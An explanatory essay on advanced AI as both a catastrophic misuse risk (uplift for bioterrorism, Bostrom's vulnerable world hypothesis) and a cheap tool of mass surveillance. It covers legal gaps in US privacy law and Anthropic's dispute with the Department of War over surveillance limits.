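# Advanced AI as a source of catastrophic risk and as a cheap means of mass surveillance

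## The two roles of AI and the question they raise

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI systems more capable than any human expert. He warned that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions of people through the misuse of biology, and that an overreaction to this risk could lead "down the road to an autocratic surveillance state". AI contributes to both dangers. It may let a single person do harm that once took a team of specialists, which strengthens the argument for watching whole populations. AI also makes it affordable to analyse video, speech and text about everyone, which used to be too expensive to be practical.

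### Motive and ability

Mass killing requires a motive and the ability to act on it. Amodei draws this point from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued about 25 years earlier that new technologies would let individuals and small groups cause destruction on a vast scale. Amodei adds that one person rarely has both the motive and the ability. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, self-discipline and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot build a nuclear weapon or start an epidemic.

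Lone actors plan and carry out attacks alone or with very few others, without an organisation's direction. Skilled ones are the exception, and they tend to become famous. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician behind the Unabomber attacks, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have orchestrated the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had skilled members, but it was an organisation rather than a lone actor.

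Amodei fears that AI will give expert ability to people who want to cause harm but lack the expertise. He compares this to technical support, since a model could guide a person of average skill through a long and difficult procedure over weeks or months and help whenever a step went wrong. This effect is usually called uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use AI, compared with the other tools available. For example, if someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with textbooks and a search engine, and a 3 in 1,000 chance with an AI model, the model triples the chance and the uplift is 2 in 1,000. Amodei reports that Anthropic measured a multiple of about this size in mid-2025, but a multiple alone does not show how large the danger is, because three times a negligible chance may still be negligible.

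Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that violent people might not use a model even if it could help them. Many of them are impulsive and would not persist for months, a pathogen might infect its maker, and a disease does not suit the military fantasies that attract some attackers. He replies that ideologically motivated terrorists do plan patiently, and that even if the motive is rare, one person who has it is enough.

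Past attacks are limited evidence on this question. Many known terrorists were fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that ability and motive rarely coincide. Amodei answers that if an attack requires great skill, those who succeed will be skilled, however many unskilled people wanted to do the same. His reasoning is sound, but it also means that the people he worries about most, those who want to attack but lack the skill, are largely missing from the historical record.

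### Plentiful recordings, scarce attention

State surveillance is much older than AI, but AI systems dramatically reduce the cost and labour of sustaining it at scale, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). Recording had already become cheap, but people still had to watch the footage. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) observed in 2019 that people had grown used to appearing on camera and generally understood that nobody would look at the footage unless something dramatic happened. The Intercept (2020) reported that police camera networks ranged from several hundred cameras in New Orleans to tens of thousands in Chicago, with only small teams of officers to watch them. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, asked readers in 2025 to imagine police on every block around the clock, noting what each passer-by wore and carried. He wrote that no one would pay for that,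 but that software could do something close to it for cents per hour of video.

The same shortage protected conversations. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance in a narrow sense, which records where people go, whom they contact and what they buy, from spying, which captures what they say. Phones and payment cards made the narrow kind cheap long ago. Spying stayed expensive because a person had to listen to the recordings and interpret them. Language models can now summarise an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. They make mistakes, as Schneier concedes, but so do human listeners, and an agency can run as many copies of a model as it can afford.

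Video analysis has changed in a similar way. Older programs learned to recognise each kind of object from huge numbers of labelled pictures, and they could find only the kinds they had learned. Newer vision-language models combine image recognition with knowledge from text. Stanley gives the example of a model that has never seen a picture of a zebra but can find one on film because it has learned from text that a zebra resembles a horse with stripes. An operator can therefore type a question in ordinary words. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a report from the Financial Times, describes intelligence officers searching city footage for two men handing a bag to each other, or for a person who has changed clothes several times in a day.

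That report also contains something close to a natural comparison between two countries that both had camera footage but differed in their ability to analyze it. Israeli intelligence used footage from Tehran's traffic cameras to help find the time and place of the meeting on 28 February 2026 at which Ayatollah Ali Khamenei died. Iran had also broken into security cameras in Israel, but it could not process the continuous stream of images and gained little from them. The comparison is limited because it rests largely on unnamed officials and because Israel combined the video with other intelligence, including human sources. Israel and its allies also devoted vast resources to finding the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, including software that looked for his stride in crowds, but soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter.

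Cheap analysis weakens a practical barrier between targeted and mass surveillance. Targeted surveillance means monitoring particular people or places on specific grounds for suspicion, as when police tap a man's phone because an informant has accused him of planning a bombing. Mass surveillance means collecting and analysing information about a population without prior suspicion of the individuals in it. One of Schneier's examples is a request for every red sedan that drove down a certain road in the past month. A mass search can identify people by what they did, rather than starting with a named person and investigating their conduct. It can also cover past events, using records that someone stored for another purpose.

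The distinction already matters in government contracts. According to a discussion published by the Hoover Institution, the US Department of Defense agreed in the summer of 2025 to contract terms with Anthropic that ruled out domestic mass surveillance and weapons that find and kill targets without human oversight. By February 2026 the two sides were in dispute. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said that Anthropic strongly preferred to keep serving the department, now called the Department of War, with the two safeguards in place, and that it would help with the move to another supplier if the department ended the relationship.

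### Collecting, analysing and acting

A surveillance system meant to stop attacks must collect information, analyse it, and act on the result. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an imagined system that does all three, the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag that continuously uploads video and sound from its cameras and microphones. AI algorithms classify the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When they detect something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station reviews the feed and may ask the wearer for an explanation or dispatch a drone or police unit.

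Bostrom's scheme is an extreme form of preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping illegal acts before anyone carries them out. An example is arresting a man while he is assembling a bomb, rather than identifying him after the explosion.

AI mainly makes the analysis cheaper. Collection became cheaper mainly because the prices of cameras, data transmission and storage fell, although Amodei expects that sufficiently powerful AI could also break into almost any computer system and gather data its owners never meant to share. Acting on the results still depends mostly on people. An alert has no effect unless someone checks it, goes to the address and persuades a court that there are grounds to hold the suspect. If software produces a hundred times as many alerts and the police force stays the same size, officers will check most of them hastily or not at all.

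Separating the two roles also shows where existing law may leave a gap. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently, such recordings would have been nearly useless because nobody could have sorted through them. With AI, an agency could transcribe them and combine them into a picture of the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. If he is right about the law, only a shortage of listeners protected public conversations, and no legislature ever had to decide whether to protect them.

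### Tempting, effective and dangerous

AI may make surveillance more tempting, more effective or more dangerous. These are separate claims, but people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Lower prices and fear both make surveillance more tempting, so governments and companies are more likely to adopt it. Bostrom describes adoption by drift, in which monitoring spreads because it is convenient, and adoption by shock, in which a visible threat frightens states into building it in a hurry. Surveillance can be adopted either way without anyone showing that it works.

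Surveillance becomes more effective when it prevents more attacks for each innocent person it burdens, so its effectiveness depends on what counts as a burden. Someone who counts only wrongful stops and arrests may find the burden small, while someone who thinks that being recorded and analysed is itself a harm will count the entire population. These two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about how effective it is, unless they first agree on what counts as a burden.

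Surveillance becomes more dangerous as the consequences of its misuse or failure grow worse. Amodei's example of misuse is a government that generates a complete list of the citizens who disagree with it, including those who have never said so openly. Failures include false accusations and an enemy taking control of the system. According to the Irish Times report, after Khamenei's death Russian security services shut down parts of a surveillance system protecting Vladimir Putin until engineers had tried to seal it off from the internet. The head of Russia's security service told regional chiefs that Israel and the United States had located the Iranian officials partly through software "backdoors" in Tehran's cameras.

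A low price can make a surveillance system more tempting without making it more effective. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 public cameras and a dozen officers to watch them. A vendor offers software that monitors every feed and sends an alert when anyone is "behaving suspiciously", and the city buys it because it costs less than one officer's salary. The software sends 20 alerts a day, and police stop one person for each, which makes 7,300 stops in a year. The only attacker that year prepares at home and looks like any other pedestrian until the attack begins. The software has prevented nothing, and all 7,300 stops were of innocent people.

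Stanley worries about tools that are just reliable enough for people to stop checking them, and real products could fit that description. He cites a test by the industry analysts IPVM in which one company's new video search returned some very impressive results and some very bad ones.

More accurate surveillance would lead to fewer false accusations, but it would also be more useful to a government that wants to suppress dissent. Schneier lists finding everyone who is plotting a crime alongside finding everyone who plans to attend a political protest. These are much the same task for the software, so a program that became better at the first would very likely become better at the second.

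### Four responses and the facts that divide them

The main responses to the problem are these:

- Use AI surveillance to prevent mass killing: Bostrom argues that if a technology ever made mass destruction easy for almost anyone, general protection would require monitoring everyone in real time, though he passes no judgement on whether the benefits would outweigh the harms.
- Refuse AI mass surveillance: Stanley called in 2019 for lawmakers to prohibit the use of video analytics for mass surveillance and to restrict its other uses.
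- Watch the use of AI instead of the population: companies such as Anthropic run classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous output, on their own models.
- Build defences that need no watching, such as air purification and rapid vaccines: *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, supports the search for alternatives by arguing that universal surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against such a technology.

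People can hold several of these views at once. Amodei, for example, calls domestic mass surveillance a bright red line, defends his company's classifiers and supports research on air purification and vaccines. He expects only limited help from biological defences, because a pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccination campaign takes organisation and time.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If AI helps attackers only a little, it gives little new reason to monitor anyone. If it helps them a lot, the case for monitoring depends on whether attackers reveal themselves early enough to be stopped, and whether a detector run on millions of people can identify them without flagging many innocent people. The case also depends on the full cost of monitoring, including the staff who must respond to alerts.

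AI companies can detect attackers through monitoring only if the attackers use models that a company can observe. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, have public parameters (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer seeing their use. If dangerous abilities spread through such models, company monitoring will miss the people who use them. Stanley expects that models for analysing video will increasingly run on local machines too, which would give many more people access to surveillance tools. It is also possible that attack tools will spread widely while the data and computing power needed to watch a population stay with a few states and companies.

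The case for refusal depends heavily on whether governments give up emergency powers once a threat has passed. A temporary system carries less risk than a permanent one, but if governments keep these powers, a measure that one government adopts against terrorists will be available to its successors for other purposes. Amodei adds that repression has always needed many people to carry out orders, and some of them refuse. How much protection their refusal still offers depends on how many of them AI can replace.

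## The case for using AI surveillance to prevent mass killing

Bostrom's 2019 paper makes the most fully developed argument for watching everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn one yet because of luck rather than careful policy.

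### The vulnerable world hypothesis

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. The motives of people and states vary widely, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

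Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants a level of harm at which even people who deeply distrust government surveillance might accept more of it.

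Nick Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen observes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all the technologies people might ever invent. Past surprises can still make it more or less plausible. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, said the atomic bomb would never go off. He was well informed for his time, but he did not expect what nature made possible.

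### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Such a bomb is physically impossible, but nobody knew that until physicists worked it out.

In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers an easy way to make nuclear weapons in 1933 and tries to keep it secret. He cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. The US government might ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain the ban in public, and some of the physicists who lost their jobs would work out the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries,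 although pieces of glass would remain scattered everywhere. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live with informants, police raids and severe penalties for possession, while in the pessimistic version society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, a few malicious people would very probably devastate civilisation. A technology that can do more harm in one use can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a pathogen that would kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would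 have to succeed.

His paper also covers other dangers, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. Domestic surveillance does little to prevent these and might make them worse, because states with tighter control over their own people can fight larger wars. The case for watching individuals therefore depends mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities.

### The apocalyptic residual

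Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. The motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He thinks it plausible that no punishment could deter some people, and that they number more than one in a million, though this estimate is his judgement and is not derived from data.

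If one person in a million were a plotter, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 of them. If police stopped 99.9 per cent, eight would still get through. Eight ruined cities would be an immense disaster, though probably short of Bostrom's threshold. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions from one release, a single success would be enough. If each of *n* plotters independently has a chance *q* of escaping the police, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. To keep this below 1 per cent with 8,000 plotters, the police could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000. Bostrom therefore asks for interception with extremely high reliability, far beyond what ordinary policing achieves.

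Halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by much less than half. Suppose that a technology devastates civilisation only if at least *N* people use it, and that nobody knows *N* in advance. Cutting the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 prevents devastation only if *N* is between 4,000 and 8,000. If *N* is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on upwards, that range contains only about 8 per cent of the probability. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the residual would remove 5 or 10 per cent of the risk.

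### Why other remedies fail in the worst cases

Deterrence depends on fear of punishment, and by definition the apocalyptic residual does not fear it enough. Secrecy fails when other scientists can make the same discovery. Bostrom thinks it can also backfire, and he suggests that the public argument over whether to publish certain bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Control of materials has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because few people have a legitimate use for enriched uranium, but it would fail for a weapon made from common household items.

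In his view, stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he thinks this mostly buys time if destruction remains easier than protection. He considers surveillance combined with the ability to intervene the only general remedy for a Type-1 vulnerability, because it does not depend on knowing in advance which materials or ideas will turn out to be dangerous.

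The surveillance would also have to be worldwide, because pathogens cross borders and a plotter could move to the country with the least surveillance. Bostrom writes that if a single malicious use could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack continuous surveillance of its citizens or some equally reliable means of prevention. He compares a state that refused on grounds of personal freedom to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to compel reluctant states, and notes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a dominant superpower could fill this role by imposing the scheme on every other country. This requirement is among the most demanding in his argument because it would mean overriding the constitutions of countries that had decided against such surveillance.

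### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom uses the "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what such policing might look like. People wear a "freedom tag" with cameras around the neck, and may take it off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. When AI software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" decides whether to question the wearer or send someone to investigate. An arrest or other penalty follows only if the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings.

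Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. AI programs and human supervisors watch for abuse by the officers. In another version, the system sends an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passes it to the authorities if at least ten of them find it suspicious. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

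The surveillance system Bostrom described as a remedy would depend on AI, because people alone could not do all the watching. If one officer could follow ten feeds at once for an eight-hour shift, watching 8 billion people around the clock would take 2.4 billion officers. Bostrom expected cheaper hardware and better AI to make the system affordable before long, perhaps at around US$140 per person a year. Encryption would offer little protection, since the cameras would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

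### Drift, shock and the problem of timing

If society drifts into such a system, Bostrom expects it to do so through a series of separate conveniences. His examples include consumer apps, targeted advertising and measures against child abuse or small-scale terrorism, along with the suppression of opposition in authoritarian states. Eventually, complete surveillance would be only a small further step.

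The alternative is a rushed programme after a disaster. Bostrom predicts, without endorsing the policy, that if easy nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities, a frightened public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter to prevent another attack. A government might, for example, lock up anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He also mentions milder measures, such as denying these suspects access to the necessary equipment, or requiring only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear the tag.

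Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a worldwide monitoring system after a clear threat appeared. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale, but the system would take many years to build. Even during the Cold War, when governments accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, they achieved only limited disarmament over several decades.

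He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government only has to switch the system on. To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might forestall a worse one started in a panic. That is possible, but a frightened government might not be satisfied with the careful system and could instead demand that its operators remove the safeguards.

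### A conditional argument and how critics read it

Bostrom argues that if a Type-1 vulnerability appeared and nothing else could close it, protection would require extremely effective preventive policing. He concludes that this is a reason for stronger surveillance, and that the reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against. He also does not defend surveillance in general, because the hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

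He names several dangers himself. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion. A dominant ideology or an intolerant majority could use ubiquitous surveillance to leave dissenters nowhere to hide. People who believe everything they do is recorded may become bland and cautious. If the wrong people captured a world government, there might be no rival system left to show that something better was possible.

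Critics and defenders of Nick Bostrom disagree about how far he recommends such surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attributed to him the view that even a small credence in his vulnerable world hypothesis requires continuous surveillance of everyone on earth. Readers who defended him objected that he calls such measures necessary only for certain technologies, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious use. The essay's author conceded some loose wording but pointed to the summary at the head of Bostrom's paper, which says that a general capacity to deal with "black ball" technologies of this kind would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

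Bostrom does not recommend building the system, as his defenders rightly point out. He says it would be necessary for one purpose, which leaves open whether that purpose justifies building it. Still, the critics are right that his claim of necessity is strong and open to challenge. Part of it follows from his definitions. For example, if cheap vaccines would keep a pathogen from devastating civilisation, the pathogen does not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. The practical question is whether any real technology fits the definition, and answering it requires evidence as well as logic.

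### Other defenders

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu support the argument indirectly by attacking one of the main objections to surveillance, that it violates a right to privacy. In their book *Unfit for the Future*, as summarised by Andersson (2014) in *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to*, they argue that human moral psychology is not equipped for dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and global warming, and that liberal democracy as it stands does not make up for this. In a later reply to a critic, *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, they deny that people have a moral right to privacy, which they define as a right that others not acquire true beliefs about them.

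Persson and Savulescu reason that briefly following or staring at someone violates no moral right, and that the mere passage of time could not create one. They add that nobody thinks an omniscient God would be immoral simply for knowing everything. The way information is gathered or used can still violate rights, and a state may grant legal rights to privacy for the common good. On this view, the question of surveillance becomes one of consequences, which suits Bostrom's argument. Yet Persson and Savulescu would justify a law against stalking because someone who watches another person for a long time probably has plans that the person would not approve of, and that reason could also count against a government that watches everyone.

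Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, sets out an argument for surveillance based on the claims that superweapons will eventually reach small groups, that somebody will then almost certainly use one, and that education could not prevent this unless it amounted to brainwashing. *Trustable monitoring*, from the futurist think tank Transpolitica, lists watching for plans to use weapons of mass destruction as one of several necessary projects, alongside countermeasures and efforts to give people hope for the future. It concedes that such monitoring could let the authorities place undue constraints on the public.

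Nielsen calls the proposed remedy extreme and doubts that its benefits outweigh its harms. But he thinks it is worth asking whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today. By provable he means very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible and practical elsewhere. He is surprised that Apple has apparently done so little harm with what it knows about him, which is more than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the average citizen. He also finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems operate with little outside oversight or competition, because this leaves many obvious improvements untried.

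The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks because, as Nielsen himself says, the company has no power of life and death over him. Bostrom's system would need police who could enter homes and make arrests, and the Stasi did harm through that kind of power as well as through its files.

### Applying the argument to AI

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) applies the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at almost every mental task. He argues that the main danger is the power such systems would give their users, whether or not the systems stay under control. They could discover cheap, catastrophic technologies that people might otherwise have taken centuries to find. They could also reduce the expertise needed to use known dangerous technologies.

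If AI speeds up discovery, people will draw from the urn faster and have less time to prepare for a black ball. AI could also lower the skill needed to use an existing technology, which could turn something only experts could use into a Type-1 vulnerability without any new discovery. Nielsen thinks safeguards on individual models would not be enough, because some developers will leave them out and users can often remove them.

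In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) thinks it better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he notes that the answer changes with institutions as well as inventions. In 1960 only great powers could threaten humanity's existence, and doing so took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he writes, bioengineering had made world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors at much lower cost. Defence may lag because it often requires whole societies to coordinate, which they can do only as fast as their institutions allow. This gradual view fits AI better than the idea of a single black ball, but it weakens the case for a complete Panopticon, because a society can add protection gradually if danger rises slowly enough for its institutions to follow.

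### How many people want mass death?

Nielsen fears that AI will increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". He cites Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, in reply to the argument that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation and that those who do may be too disturbed or disorganised to manage it. By the mid-1990s the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them educated Japanese in their twenties and thirties, and some had real scientific expertise. After a failed attempt to win political power in 1990, its leaders turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about.

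Aum shows that the motive for mass killing exists and can attract capable people. It is much weaker evidence of how common the motive is among people acting alone, and most of its members did not know what the leaders were planning. It is also not an obvious argument for mass surveillance, because an organisation that recruits scientists, runs weapons programmes and buys an Australian sheep station to look for uranium leaves plenty of evidence for a targeted investigation. The case for watching everyone depends on attackers who give investigators no such grounds for suspicion.

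Bostrom's estimate could also be far too high. People with some of the motives he lists, such as extortion, want something and might respond to threats or negotiation. If the true figure were one in 100 million, there would be about 80 such people in the world. That would weaken his argument about moderately destructive technologies, such as one that destroys one city per user, because 80 ruined cities might fall short of his threshold while 8,000 would not. It would barely affect his argument about the most extreme technologies, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, because 80 people would still be far too many.

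### Narrower measures

Many threats can be guarded against without watching everyone. Bostrom himself recommends starting with partial measures in biotechnology, including background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter know-your-customer rules. A few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, rather than anyone being allowed to buy a synthesis machine. When a dangerous technique is new and only specialists can use it, screening those specialists could reduce the risk for several years.

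He replies that such measures cover only some threats and may work only for a while. Laboratory controls already have gaps. Rules differ between countries and focus on samples of dangerous organisms, while the danger increasingly lies in information and technology. Nielsen likewise thinks that responding to problems as they arise will work well in the short term, but he doubts that institutions can keep up if AI produces sudden jumps in capability.

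If an attack requires a rare ingredient or a specialised machine, governments can monitor that item instead of the whole population, but if it requires only common goods, they have to watch people. Watching people works only if preparation looks different from ordinary life and takes long enough for someone to intervene. A person mixing household chemicals in a kitchen might be cleaning, cooking or building a weapon, and a camera helps only if the software or an officer can tell which. Universal surveillance is therefore most useful against threats whose materials are too common to control but whose preparation is recognisable. Bostrom acknowledges that feasibility depends on these details, though he thinks surveillance could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

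## The case for refusing AI mass surveillance

Opponents of AI mass surveillance are concerned with software that can already read, listen and watch far more cheaply than people can, whereas Bostrom's argument depends on a technology that may never exist. These opponents want governments to prohibit the use of such software on whole populations now, before agencies come to depend on it.

### The protection that labour gave

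During the Vietnam War, a US Army programme called CONUS Intel monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war protests and women's liberation groups. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, it ran some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The army was willing to spy on lawful political activity, but it could not have watched everyone, because covering the 200 million or so Americans of the time at the same ratio would have taken about 3 million agents.

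In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the same shortage of staff still protects people from mass surveillance, but that AI removes it. He estimates that using AI to monitor every camera in America would cost about $30 billion a year, and he expects that cost to fall quickly. After that, he writes, the only protection left is the political expectation "that this is not something we do here". He praises Anthropic's refusal to allow such uses because it strengthens that expectation.

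A norm of this kind is weak protection on its own, because an agency can depart from it in small steps and nobody can enforce it in court. Opponents of mass surveillance therefore want a law, and they want it passed before such a system is running. Amodei fears that a powerful AI system could search billions of conversations for pockets of disloyalty, which a government could then stamp out before they grew. If so, the people most likely to campaign against surveillance would be among the first it found, and a ban would be much harder to pass once the system was running. Nobody has shown that software can do this reliably across a whole country, but if a legislature waits for a working system to prove it, the law may by then be impossible to pass.

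### Three gaps in United States law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant. Its protection is weakest for records that companies hold, data the government buys and what people say in public.

Courts traditionally held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a third party, such as a bank or phone company. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it required a warrant to make phone companies hand over seven days of location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended that reasoning to even short periods of location history, because a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Dwarkesh's claim that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share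 with third parties is therefore too broad, at least for location.

The government can avoid these rulings by buying data. Phone apps collect location and browsing data, brokers sell it, and federal agencies maintain that *Carpenter* covers only records they force a company to produce. Just Security lists several purchases that journalists and lawmakers have uncovered. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history. The Department of Defense has acknowledged buying commercial data but has not disclosed how much.

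Internal rules do little to close this gap. A 2024 policy framework provides extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data, but it does not list location tracking as an example, and each agency decides for itself whether a dataset qualifies. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. The replacement requires respect for civil liberties but does not explain how agencies should ensure it.

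Amodei's example of AI interpreting recorded street-corner conversations relies on a gap in legal protection for speech in public. He offers it as a reply to people who think the Fourth Amendment already forbids domestic mass surveillance. He thinks such recording is probably constitutional, but a court might disagree. In *Carpenter* the judges objected to location records because they add up to a detailed chronicle of a person's life, and millions of combined recordings could do the same. Still, eight years passed between *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, so a programme of this kind could run for a long time before the Supreme Court ruled on it.

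Language models make the gap in purchased data more serious. Older programs, such as one that the US immigration agency ICE used, linked records that shared a name or phone number. Language models can also identify people from the content and style of their writing. Researchers have used them to match pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and to identify some participants in a set of interviews published without identifying details. An analyst can also ask a model to find people with a given trait, such as being likely to attend a protest against ICE or organise an anti-abortion rally.

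The AI's answers may be wrong. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. An analyst may still act on a doubtful answer, because missing a real threat could bring more blame than pursuing an innocent person. That person might then end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

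Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War tested whether a company's refusal could fill these gaps. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither see how the department used the model nor block a prohibited use.

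In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei explained in emails that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better engineering could remove only the second objection, because the first would apply even to a perfect model.

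On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

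The department said Anthropic's restriction on surveillance was unnecessary. Its chief technology officer said that the law and Pentagon policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans, and NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for this. The restriction would have limited the department little if both sides had meant the same thing by "mass surveillance", but the department does not count buying commercial data as surveillance. The privacy group EPIC cites a New York Times report that the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. If that report is accurate, the two sides disagreed about a real use of the model as well as about who should have the final say.

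On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even for work unrelated to the military. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

### What the courts decided

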